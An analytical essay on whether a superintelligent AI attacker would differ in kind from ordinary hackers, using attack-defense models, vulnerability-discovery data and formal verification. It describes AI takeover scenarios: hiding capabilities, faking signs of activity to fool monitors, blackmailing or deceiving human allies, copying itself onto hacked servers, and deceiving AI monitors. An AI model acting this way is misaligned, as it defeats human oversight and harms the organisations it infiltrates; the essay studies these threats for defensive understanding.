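Software developers at Google may test several designs in a day, while space probe designers plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. MIRI argues that every real test is slow to a mind that thinks much faster than a person, so such a mind can plan and simulate everything the way probe designers do. In Cold Takes' summary, Bostrom's superintelligence also makes better plans than people could imagine and avoids any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop. A hacker with these abilities could build a replica of the target network, rehearse the whole intrusion and prepare for each thing that might go wrong. Because errors compound over a long plan, being slightly more reliable at each step could make the attacker much more likely to finish.

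Rehearsing an intrusion on a replica works only if the replica resembles the target. Designers of a space probe know how gravity will act on the way to Mars, but an intruder may not know that an administrator recently changed the firewall settings. Even space probes can fail because of a false assumption. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another team's software treated them as metric. More rehearsal helps only if it would expose the false assumption.

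An attacker that recovers well from errors is more plausible than one that never makes them. MIRI illustrates this with the chess engine Stockfish, which changes its plan as soon as its opponent blocks it. An intruder that noticed a failed step within a second could often repair the damage before anyone read the logs.

Weaker attackers can make up for unreliability by trying repeatedly, as long as a failed attempt doesn't prevent the next one. Against an online shop that can be attacked every night, a thousand clumsy attempts may achieve what one perfect plan would. Running more copies of an AI system helps much less if the first copy's mistake ruins the chances of the others, for example because the operator disconnects the plant after any alarm. But a moderately capable system could also rehearse for longer, and human teams have carried out long and delicate operations, including Stuxnet,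 the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges. Better planning therefore looks like a difference of degree, except perhaps against targets that allow only one attempt and can't be studied for long beforehand.

### Staying undetected

MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to conceal its abilities and to stay undetectable, or make itself indispensable, until it can strike decisively. On a computer network, this would mean predicting what the defenders watch. Security software typically raises an alarm when activity matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern, as when a payroll clerk's account copies ten thousand files at three in the morning. An attacker that knew what would trigger the alarm could copy fifty files a day during office hours instead. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a more elaborate deception in which AIs working for a company exploit security holes in its servers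 to fake the signs of their own activity. They appear to be making money for the company while they use its machines for something else.

The attacker first has to learn what the defenders watch. It can buy a popular detection product and practice against it in private, but it can't buy a trap that one administrator has set. Suppose she creates an account that nobody uses and sets an alarm for any login. If nothing visible to the attacker distinguishes this account from a real one, greater intelligence can't help the attacker tell them apart. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay based on their report for the research organization RAND, argue that a superintelligence would still have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. The decoy account is a small example of a limit on information. But the administrator may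 have forgotten to give the account a believable history, and a very observant attacker could notice that.

The attacker must also be able to reach its goal through activity that looks normal. A spy who reads ten emails a day may never stand out, but an attacker who shuts down a power station can hide only the preparations, because everyone in the area will notice the result.

An aggressive attacker can't make up for poor concealment with more attempts, since each one is another chance to raise the alarm. Against a defender who responds quickly, a system that hides well can therefore be different in kind from an aggressive attacker. Its advantage over a moderately capable system is smaller, because that system can also practice on the same products, move slowly and imitate ordinary employees. Even human intruders have stayed inside networks for months, as they did at Equifax. To show that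 the stronger system is different in kind from a moderately capable one, someone would have to find a detector that catches patient professionals every time but misses the stronger system.

### Persuading insiders

Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names. Persuasion can also strengthen a technical attack. If an intruder reads in a stolen email that an engineer is waiting for a call about her password, a fake call from the help desk will seem routine to her. Her login may then open a machine that the intruder had no exploit for.

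The Spectator recounts a role-play that Yudkowsky ran in 2002 to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. A person played the AI over an online chat and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the AI was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them. At least two released it anyway, although others refused. The result suggests that relying on one person's resolve is risky, but it is poor evidence that superintelligence would be the deciding factor. The persuader was human, and the gatekeepers risked much less than an employee who might lose a job or go to prison.

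Jim Rutt, a podcast host who hacked telephone systems in the 1970s, told Soares that his real skill had been pretending to be someone else and talking people into breaking the rules, which he said was "remarkably easy". He concluded that a smart enough computer could manipulate people without hacking anything, but his story also shows that the job may require little intelligence. An attacker can message all five thousand employees of a company and needs only one who will give a password to a stranger.

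Greater persuasive skill should matter more where the attacker has to win over particular people. Suppose three officers have to turn their keys together to open a vault, and each would refuse any human visitor. A system that could reliably persuade all three would differ in kind from a human con artist. Neither the role-play nor Rutt's experience shows that such influence is possible. In ordinary organizations, where one careless employee is enough, a more persuasive attacker would differ only in degree.

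### Fast copies that share what they learn

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI calls this a minimum because computers could run even faster and digital minds should be able to think and share information better than people can.

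Karnofsky's argument from numbers, which he also makes on Cold Takes, doesn't depend on such speed. He estimates that there could be several hundred million copies by assuming, based on Cotra's report, that training the AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year each, roughly a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. If running a copy took ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million. Karnofsky adds that the copies could reach billions by earning money to rent more computers and by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware.

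*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post on how an AI without a body could gain power, applies the idea to hacking. Looking for vulnerabilities can be tedious for a human specialist, but an equally skilled AI could search a wide range of public code, operating systems and devices comparatively quickly, which the post calls "shotgun hacking". If one percent of Karnofsky's 300 million copies took it up, there would be three million full-time hackers. If one of them discovered that a common office router accepts a malformed command, the others could try it on the routers they had access to within seconds. Human hackers also share their discoveries, but more slowly, and they often keep the best ones secret or sell them.

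Thinking faster and running more copies would help an attacker only up to a point. MIRI concedes that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster, because of traffic and time spent in the store. A server that accepts five login attempts an hour will accept no more from an attacker that thinks ten thousand times faster. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, in which case adding more copies does little for the search. The copies also have to communicate, which gives defenders something to look for.

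This mechanism gives only a difference of degree, because the owner of a moderately capable system can also run many copies of it. A difference of kind would have to come from the better thinking that MIRI adds to its minimum. If one copy knows half of an exploit and another knows the other half, sharing puts both halves in the same place, but some copy must still be clever enough to see that they fit together.

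### Corrupting the defenders' tools

Defenders see most of what happens on their networks through software, such as programs that collect logs, scan for known flaws and install updates. An attacker that controls this software can use it to hide an intrusion or carry one out. *Memetic Judo #2* suggests that an AI could use fake developer accounts to build secret backdoors into open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Karnofsky imagines AIs that outnumber cybersecurity workers and cooperate with the AIs meant to help those workers.

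In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor using a compiler, the program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. The corrupted compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and it adds the code for this tampering whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Defenders can recompile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, but this works only if the attacker hasn't corrupted both compilers in the same way.

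A more intelligent attacker could write changes that look more innocent to reviewers. It might also be better at finding obscure components that thousands of products depend on, and at making several corrupted tools give consistent false reports. It would still succeed only if reviewers missed the change and defenders had no independent way to check their tools.

People can already do much of this without superhuman skill. Someone spent years gaining the trust of the developers of XZ Utils, a widely used set of open-source compression tools, and then planted a backdoor in it. Runtime Verification also reports that Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, shipped a backdoor because an attacker had compromised a component its software depended on.

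Weaker attackers can corrupt defenders' tools, and greater intelligence should mainly help such attacks succeed more often and stay hidden longer. Corrupting every independent check at once is harder. An attacker that could do this would be a different kind of threat, because it could defeat defenses that survive any number of separate backdoors. But the attacker might not need to be superintelligent. If a bank's code reviewer, log monitor and incident investigator are all copies of one AI model, an attacker that learns to deceive that model or get it to cooperate may get past all three.

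### Whether the attacker needs superintelligence

Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine another planet with a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He says we would have good reason to worry, even though none of them would be smarter than the best of us.

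Karnofsky's argument also relies on poor security. His general sense is that exploitable flaws are common and that finding plenty of them takes only ordinary competence. He cites a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations and a cartoon, and admits that part of this evidence is not exactly rigorous. Weak evidence is enough, though, because his argument needs only some servers to be vulnerable, and he does not claim that all of them are.

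He applies the same reasoning to a world that runs only a few human-level AIs. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he says this world would have "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and earn money to rent more computers. From outside, this might look like a few people running a trading business. If the copies then used the extra computing power to build a stronger system, hacking would have come before superintelligence and helped to produce it.

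A weak point in the argument from numbers is its assumption that AIs coordinate with one another against people, which Karnofsky makes for the sake of argument. In reply to the idea of a balance of power between companies and governments, he says the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. That is correct if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. But if 150 million copies attack and another 150 million faithfully find and patch flaws, the total no longer decides the outcome. The defenders might still lose, because they have to protect old equipment that nobody can patch, but that needs a separate argument.

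Karnofsky's reasoning also supports the conclusion that attackers could do terrible harm to civilization by entering only the poorly defended half of its systems. This is different from the claim that a superintelligent system could break into almost any computer. An attacker would not need greater intelligence to get into a water company that still uses a factory password. But a sound program on a well-guarded machine might stop 300 million competent attackers for the same reason it stops one. Superintelligence would make the difference there only if it let an attacker find a flaw that all the others had missed, or a way around the program.

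## What models of attack and defense predict

Mathematical models of attack and defense calculate outcomes from assumptions about how many flaws a program has, how fast each side finds them and what happens after a failed attempt. They can't establish how clever a future attacker will be, but they can help people who disagree about superintelligent hackers see which assumption they disagree about.

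### Anderson's lone attacker

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed much bad security on economics and gave an early example of attack and defense. In the example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs in its software before Paddy does. The software is about as complex as Windows 2000 and has a million bugs. A tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and he gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

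On Anderson's inputs, Paddy should find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug in a year. Brian should find 10,000 in the same time, which gives him a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson instead writes 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance, both ten times too high. He gives the correct figures in his later textbook, where he retells the story with different characters in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*. The correction strengthens his argument, since the defender does even worse than he first wrote.

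In the textbook version, the defender then recruits 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises testing to 100 million hours a year. Anderson writes that the defender will find the attacker's bug after ten years, but that is true only on average. After those billion hours, the chance of having found any particular bug is 63 percent. The attacker has about ten bugs by then, and the defender should still be missing nearly four, with about a 1 percent chance of knowing all ten.

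Paddy is no cleverer than Brian's testers, but he wins because he needs to find only one bug and Brian needs to find them all. On these numbers, an attacker of modest skill can get into any large program, and superintelligence would add little. Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy could then restore his advantage by recruiting a hundred volunteers, and Brian's side would still be working a hundred times as many hours as theirs. Second, one repair, such as a better compiler, might remove many similar bugs at once. Third, engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, which Anderson considers the real solution.

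The example also depends on testers being scarce. If one percent of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies tested software day and night, they would put in about 26 billion hours a year, 26 times the average needed to find a particular bug. If they worked for Brian and were as good as his human testers, they would almost certainly find all million bugs within the year, leaving none for Paddy.

### More effort on both sides

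Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attacker and defender both keep increasing their efforts. In their model the attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. If a system has *N* flaws, and the two sides' efforts are enough for *A* and *D* discoveries, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

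The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share that the defender missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

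Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so a country that doubles its spending and finishes the wall more than doubles its protection. They allow that other conflicts may work differently. When a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor may miss, and doubling both arsenals doubles the number of missiles that get through. The ship probably can't solve this by firing many more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way. Software flaws are more like the wall, because a fixed flaw stays fixed no matter how many attackers look for it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people, to later work. Phishing may be more like the missiles, because an employee who ignores one fake message can still fall for the next.

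The following illustration has the same shape but lets both sides run into diminishing returns. Its numbers are invented. A program has *N* flaws, and a searcher finds each of them at a rate *r* per hour. The defender searches for *T* hours and patches everything that turns up, and then the attacker searches for *t* hours. The defender misses a given flaw with probability e^(−*rT*), and the attacker finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*rt*). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore:

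*N* · e^(−*rT*) · (1 − e^(−*rt*))

If *N* is 1,000, *rT* is 0.1 and *rt* is 0.01, the defender works ten times as long as the attacker, and the attacker can expect about 9 usable flaws. If both sides work ten times as long, the number rises to 35, which is close to its maximum. If both work a hundred times as long as in the first case, it falls to 0.03.

Suppose the program has another 50 flaws that only the attacker can recognize. A defender could read the faulty lines and see nothing wrong. The table shows both kinds of flaw.

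| Effort on both sides | Usable ordinary flaws | Usable flaws only the attacker can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 35 | 5 |
| 100 times | 0.03 | 32 |
| 1,000 times | Practically none | 50 |

At the starting level of defensive effort, flaws that only the attacker can see hardly matter, because the attacker already has nine ordinary ones. If defenders put in a hundred times the effort, those special flaws are the only ones the attacker has left. So the better defenders get at finding ordinary flaws, the more an attacker gains from seeing flaws they can't.

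When a single flaw is enough to get in, an attacker with 9 usable flaws is no worse off than one with 35, so the chance of having at least one matters more than the expected number. If the program has only ordinary flaws, that chance is still 93 percent at fifty times the starting effort but only 3 percent at a hundred times. A single special flaw in the program raises the chance at a hundred times the effort from 3 percent to about 64 percent.

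These results change completely if the defender has an equally good searcher. A defender who ran the same system for as many hours as the attacker would find nearly all of the 50 special flaws. With a tenth of those hours, the defender would leave about 12 for the attacker. The calculation also assumes that the defender searches and patches before the attacker starts. If the attacker went first, with a hundred times the starting effort, it could use more than 600 ordinary flaws and would not need the special ones. The third and fourth premises of Buterin's argument are that defenders will have a system about as strong as the attacker's and will use it in time. In this model, whether those premises hold matters more than the attacker's exact level of intelligence.

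The defender's late victory also depends on all ordinary flaws being equally easy to find. Anderson's textbook chapter describes evidence that in real programs some are harder to find than others. The chance that a single bug escapes notice falls exponentially with testing, but in large systems the chance that the next test finds a bug falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests so far. The decline is slower because testing removes the easy bugs first and leaves the hard ones. Researchers first saw this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and other studies confirmed it.

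If security flaws follow the same law, an attacker who searches for *t* hours after the defender has searched for *T* can expect *k* · ln(1 + *t*/*T*) usable flaws, where *k* is a constant that depends on the code. The formula adds up the failure rate *k*/*s* over the attacker's hours, from *s* = *T* to *s* = *T* + *t*. The result depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so an attacker who works a tenth as long as the defender can expect about 0.095*k* flaws whether the defender has worked for a week or a century. If both efforts grew by the same factor, neither side would gain. A program with a finite number of flaws can't follow this law forever, but the point at which the defender wins may be much further away than the table suggests.

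### How often two searchers find the same flaw

How much defenders gain from searching for flaws depends on how often they find the same ones attackers have. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that this happens so rarely that defensive searching barely reduces the number of flaws attackers have. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that their model matches his conclusion at low levels of effort and differs only at high levels.

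Measurements from the 2010s mostly show low overlap between the vulnerabilities that different parties find. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile each year. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this the most sophisticated analysis to date but did not consider it conclusive. In *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used a much larger set of bug reports, mostly for browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered within a year. An attacker with 20 stockpiled zero-days would lose about one a year at RAND's rate and three or four at the higher rate.

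RAND counted private exploits, whose owners had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. The other study counted bug reports for products that many people examine, often for a reward. Those reports may understate the overlap, because nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that the maker has already patched.

If a year of outside searching stands for the defender's effort, the 5.7 percent rate corresponds to an *rT* of about 0.06 and the 20 percent rate to about 0.22. In the illustration, the attacker's haul is largest when *rT* is close to 1. Human defenders in the 2010s were therefore well below that value, in the range where more effort on both sides helps the attacker.

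The supply of flaws can be limited even when overlap is low. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62 percent had been in the code since before the period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, as one would expect if searchers were using up the supply. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for an old flaw.

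In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), the thousands of candidates included long-lived bugs in OpenBSD. Careful people had been reading that code for decades, and serious bugs remained despite the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured. This is some evidence that some flaws are much easier for one searcher to find than for another. It isn't evidence that there are flaws only a superintelligent system could recognize, since Mythos Preview is not superintelligent and people understood the bugs once they had seen them.

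*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the model made most of its finds because nobody had ever searched most of the affected programs for vulnerabilities, which left many that were easy to find. Human attackers and defenders had each examined a small part of an enormous amount of code, which the post calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing, which feeds a program vast numbers of strange inputs to make it crash, did not change this much because it takes a lot of work to set up for each program. AI models can read code almost anywhere, and the post predicts that they will lead to dense sampling, in which defenders find nearly every vulnerability.

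The writer's best guess, described as such in the post, is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they covered. If so, no later model could find as many old flaws in that code, because fewer remain. In the illustration, finding 75 percent corresponds to an *rT* of about 1.4, just past the peak. A second search of the same quality would leave about 6 percent of the original flaws, if those missed the first time are no harder to find than the rest. The writer lists some that may be harder, including race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The writer is least sure how far the difficulty of the cryptographic ones extends.

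The bugs found in Mozilla's Firefox browser show why it is hard to separate a model's skill from the effort put into the search. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla later credited the newer Mythos Preview with 271 bugs fixed in a single version, 180 of them high-severity. These totals don't show how many of the 271 the older model would have found with the same tools and running time.

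*Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that if attacker and defender use the same AI model, their discoveries should overlap more than those of two people. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that more correlation between discoveries favors the defender. If the attacker finds only what the defender has already found, the attacker has no zero-days. But an attacker can deliberately avoid the overlap. The post notes that attackers concentrate on parts of programs that they know nobody has fuzzed, and the public service OSS-Fuzz publishes reports of which parts those are. If no defender had a similar system, a superintelligent attacker would have the least overlap of all.

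### When persistence is enough

Finding a flaw is only one part of an intrusion, and attempts against a live network carry a risk that searching code in private does not. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the defender notices a failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. Every attempt ends in success, in detection, or in a harmless failure after which the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before detection is:

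*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If *d* is 0.05, an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt eventually gets in 2 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an attacker with a one-in-ten chance. The formula allows for unlimited attempts, so the weaker attacker can't get past 2 percent by persisting. If *d* is zero, both attackers always get in eventually, although the weaker one needs a thousand attempts on average. Whether they differ in degree or in kind therefore depends on the defender's alarms as well as on the attackers.

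An attacker can make up for low accuracy with stealth. One that still succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, but whose failures the defender notices only once in ten thousand, gets in 91 percent of the time. MIRI expects a superintelligent system that hides well to have this advantage, but any attacker has it against an old industrial controller that keeps no logs.

An aggressive attacker can also move on to another target. With a 2 percent chance at each of a hundred companies, it has an 87 percent chance of getting into at least one, as long as the companies don't warn one another. That is enough for a criminal who will take any company's money, but it is little help to a spy who wants one particular company's plans. Running more copies of the system against a single target helps only if the others can continue after one is shut out.

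None of this shows that the better attacker has to be superintelligent. A good professional may be able to succeed once in ten attempts, and if so, the difference in kind is between the aggressive attacker and every competent one.

In a long intrusion, small differences in how reliably an attacker completes each step produce large differences in its chance of success. For example, one simulated intrusion that researchers use to test AI models has 32 steps. If an attacker gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing all 32 is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. At 95 percent per step the chance is 19 percent, and at 99 percent it is 72 percent. Someone who saw only the final results might mistake a steady improvement in reliability for a sudden new ability.

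Retrying failed steps can also close much of this gap. If the less reliable attacker can safely repeat each failed step once, its chance of completing each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, because it fails only when both tries fail. It then completes the chain 72 percent of the time, as often as the more reliable attacker does without retries. This works only if the second try doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

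Attackers usually have several routes to choose from, each with several defenses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this an "OR-of-ANDs" structure in *Core Collapse* (2026). The attacker needs only one route to work, but has to get past every defense on it. If a network has ten routes with three defenses each, and an attacker gets past any one defense with probability 0.1, then each route works one time in a thousand and the attacker's overall chance is about 1 percent. With a thousand routes, it would be 63 percent. A fourth defense on every route would cut that to about 10 percent.

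Skill compounds in the same way. With ten routes, an attacker who gets past each defense half the time has a 74 percent chance of getting in, compared with 1 percent for one who gets past each defense a tenth of the time. The less skilled attacker would need more than a thousand routes to do as well, and attackers can't add routes to most networks at will. These figures assume that the defenses fail independently. If all three run on the same faulty operating system, one exploit may get past them together, leaving the network with, in effect, a single layer of protection.

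### What the models leave out

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that defenders invest at least something in security. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many don't. They call companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". Only 32 percent of British businesses, for instance, had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the illustration above, at a hundred times the starting effort, the attacker has 632 usable flaws if the defender never searches or patches, compared with 0.03 if the defender does both. When software makers get better at finding flaws, companies that don't install the patches don't benefit.

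Murphy and Stone think such companies have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and many other steps of an intrusion also needed a person. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in labor, succeeds one time in ten and brings in $20,000 when it does. The expected income is $2,000, which is less than the labor costs. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the attack becomes profitable, although neither the attacker's skill nor the victim's defenses have changed. This alone could cause a great deal of new damage, even if the AI systems are only moderately capable and use only known methods.

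Another omission is the work between finding a flaw and removing it. Pesoli and colleagues divide a defender's costs into five parts: generating candidate reports, checking them, assessing how serious each flaw is, preparing a fix, and getting that fix reviewed and released. AI has made the first part much cheaper. But even if reports were free to generate, the cost per real flaw would be at least the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that are real. If checking a report takes an hour at $100 an hour and one report in ten is real, each real flaw costs at least $1,000 before anyone starts on a fix.

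Checking can also take less effort if AI does it reliably, so this bottleneck need not be permanent, but for now it is large. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts figures from Anthropic's project to secure widely used software, which show 23,019 finds but only 88 published advisories, with 1,006 vulnerabilities still unpatched. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so it overstates how soon a large number of discoveries would protect anyone.

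Paying more people to find flaws could worsen the shortage of people who repair them. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model of the zero-day market developed with the MIT researcher Michael Siegel, warns that high rewards may tempt developers to stop working on their own software and hunt for individual vulnerabilities in it instead. HackerOne runs reward programs for such hunters, so the warning goes somewhat against its own interest. The model was meant to find better ways for defenders to reduce attackers' stockpile of vulnerabilities than outbidding them.

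A flaw is also not the same as a finished exploit. Pesoli and colleagues stress that a bug that crashes a program may give an attacker no useful control, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-protected one. High-end attackers often need several flaws that work together. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, but that price was for a working, exclusive method of entry, and no ordinary bug would fetch it. If an attack needs three suitable flaws in sequence and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each one independently, the chance of finding all three is 0.8 percent. Removing some of the flaws can therefore hurt an attacker more than in proportion to their number, though a system that is unusually good at combining flaws would be hurt less.

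Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected a much wider range of considerations from the literature: nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 further propositions about cyber conflict. He asked how AI would affect each and found no single answer. Some arguments on the two lists sound contradictory, such as the claims that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate all defenses. Both can be true, as the example with ten routes shows, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed but must get past every defense on that route.

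A model that counts flaws leaves out several of Lohn's defensive arguments. Defenders decide how their networks are set up and can observe them, and attacks take time, which gives defenders a chance to respond. A resilient defender can also recover after an attack succeeds. An intrusion that could close a hospital with no backups may be only a nuisance to one that can restore its records within an hour, but the model would give both cases the same score.

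The models also omit some of the attackers' advantages. Attackers choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, whereas in the models they have a fixed target and a fixed number of hours. Defenders have to keep their systems running reliably, and they face more bureaucracy. An attacker can try a risky exploit at any time, but the administrator of a payment system may need a week of tests and two signatures before installing the patch. A faster AI would shorten the tests, but it would shorten the wait for signatures only if the people in charge changed the rules.

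Lohn considers five levels of AI: the status quo, reliable systems, systems with expert skill, systems that reach hard limits, and systems that break them. The last level comes closest to a superintelligent system. He describes his assessments in general as preliminary and uncertain. He also doubts that a single offense-defense balance is worth defining, because people use the term for cost, damage, political influence and inconvenience. Cost is the easiest to put into a formula, but cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million, so a calculated ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's could be off by almost as much.

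## What proofs and the limits of computation rule out

Mathematicians and engineers can sometimes prove that a system has no flaw for an attacker to find, but these guarantees differ in strength. Information-theoretic security holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Computational security holds only as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem. Formal verification shows that a program meets its specification, which protects a real machine only if the specification is right and the hardware behaves as the engineers assumed.

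### Secrets that leave nothing to work out

The one-time pad is the standard example of information-theoretic security. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by the corresponding letter of the key. An attacker who intercepts six letters can find a key that turns them into ATTACK and another, equally likely, that turns them into DEFEND. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the attacker, because the intercepted text fits every message of that length equally well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949.

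The scheme can still fail if people reuse the key. In the 1940s, Soviet staff issued duplicate pages of key, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. A spy can also steal the key or photograph the message on the recipient's desk. And sharing so much key in advance is impractical for most purposes.

Limits on guessing work in the same way. If a bank picks four-digit PINs at random and blocks a card after three wrong tries, a thief who knows nothing else has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, however intelligent he is. If customers choose their own PINs, a clever thief can do better by trying birthdays.

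### Encryption that a better mathematician might break

Encryption on the internet uses short keys, so trying every key would work in principle. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all, and a million such machines would still take about 11 million years. An attacker therefore needs a shortcut. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

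Cryptographers prove conditional statements. In *Vitalik*, a May essay on verified code, Buterin (2026) describes a machine-checked proof about the messaging app Signal. It concerns a way for two people to agree on a secret in public. They choose secret numbers *a* and *b* and send each other *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, calculated in a number system where recovering *a* and *b* seems to be hard. Both can then compute *gᵃᵇ*. By the theorem, an eavesdropper who can tell Signal's key from a random one can also tell *gᵃᵇ* from a random value. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do the latter efficiently, but they haven't proved it. The theorem covers only attackers who listen without altering the messages.

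Mathematicians have overturned such assumptions before. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly recover *a* from *gᵃ*. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers had not connected with the problem.

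Encryption is one of the more plausible areas where a superintelligent system could be a different kind of threat. Millions of competent attackers would fail if they only tried keys, but an attacker who found a mathematical shortcut could read everything whose encryption relied on the same problem being hard. Nobody knows whether such a shortcut exists, and if none does, a superintelligent system would fail too. Defenders can hedge by combining two schemes that depend on unrelated problems, so that an attacker has to break both.

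### How engineers verified the seL4 kernel

Most intruders bypass encryption by attacking the software. Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave incorrectly. This limits both attackers and defenders, however intelligent they are, but engineers can still prove that a particular program has certain properties, especially if they designed it to make such proofs easier.

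The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can expose everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It is small because most of what an operating system does, including running device drivers, happens outside it. They verified it in four steps:

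1. They wrote an abstract specification, which states what each request to the kernel should do without fixing how. It takes 4,900 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.
2. They built a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into a more detailed specification that includes every data structure.
3. They rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast.
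4. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does.

The proof consists of many small statements of the form "if *P* holds before a piece of code runs, *Q* holds afterwards." *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about capabilities, the tokens that let a program use an object in memory. If no reference in memory points to a missing object before two valid capabilities are swapped, none does afterwards. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 conditions that every operation must preserve. Together these rule out crashes, endless loops and subversion of the kernel by malformed requests.

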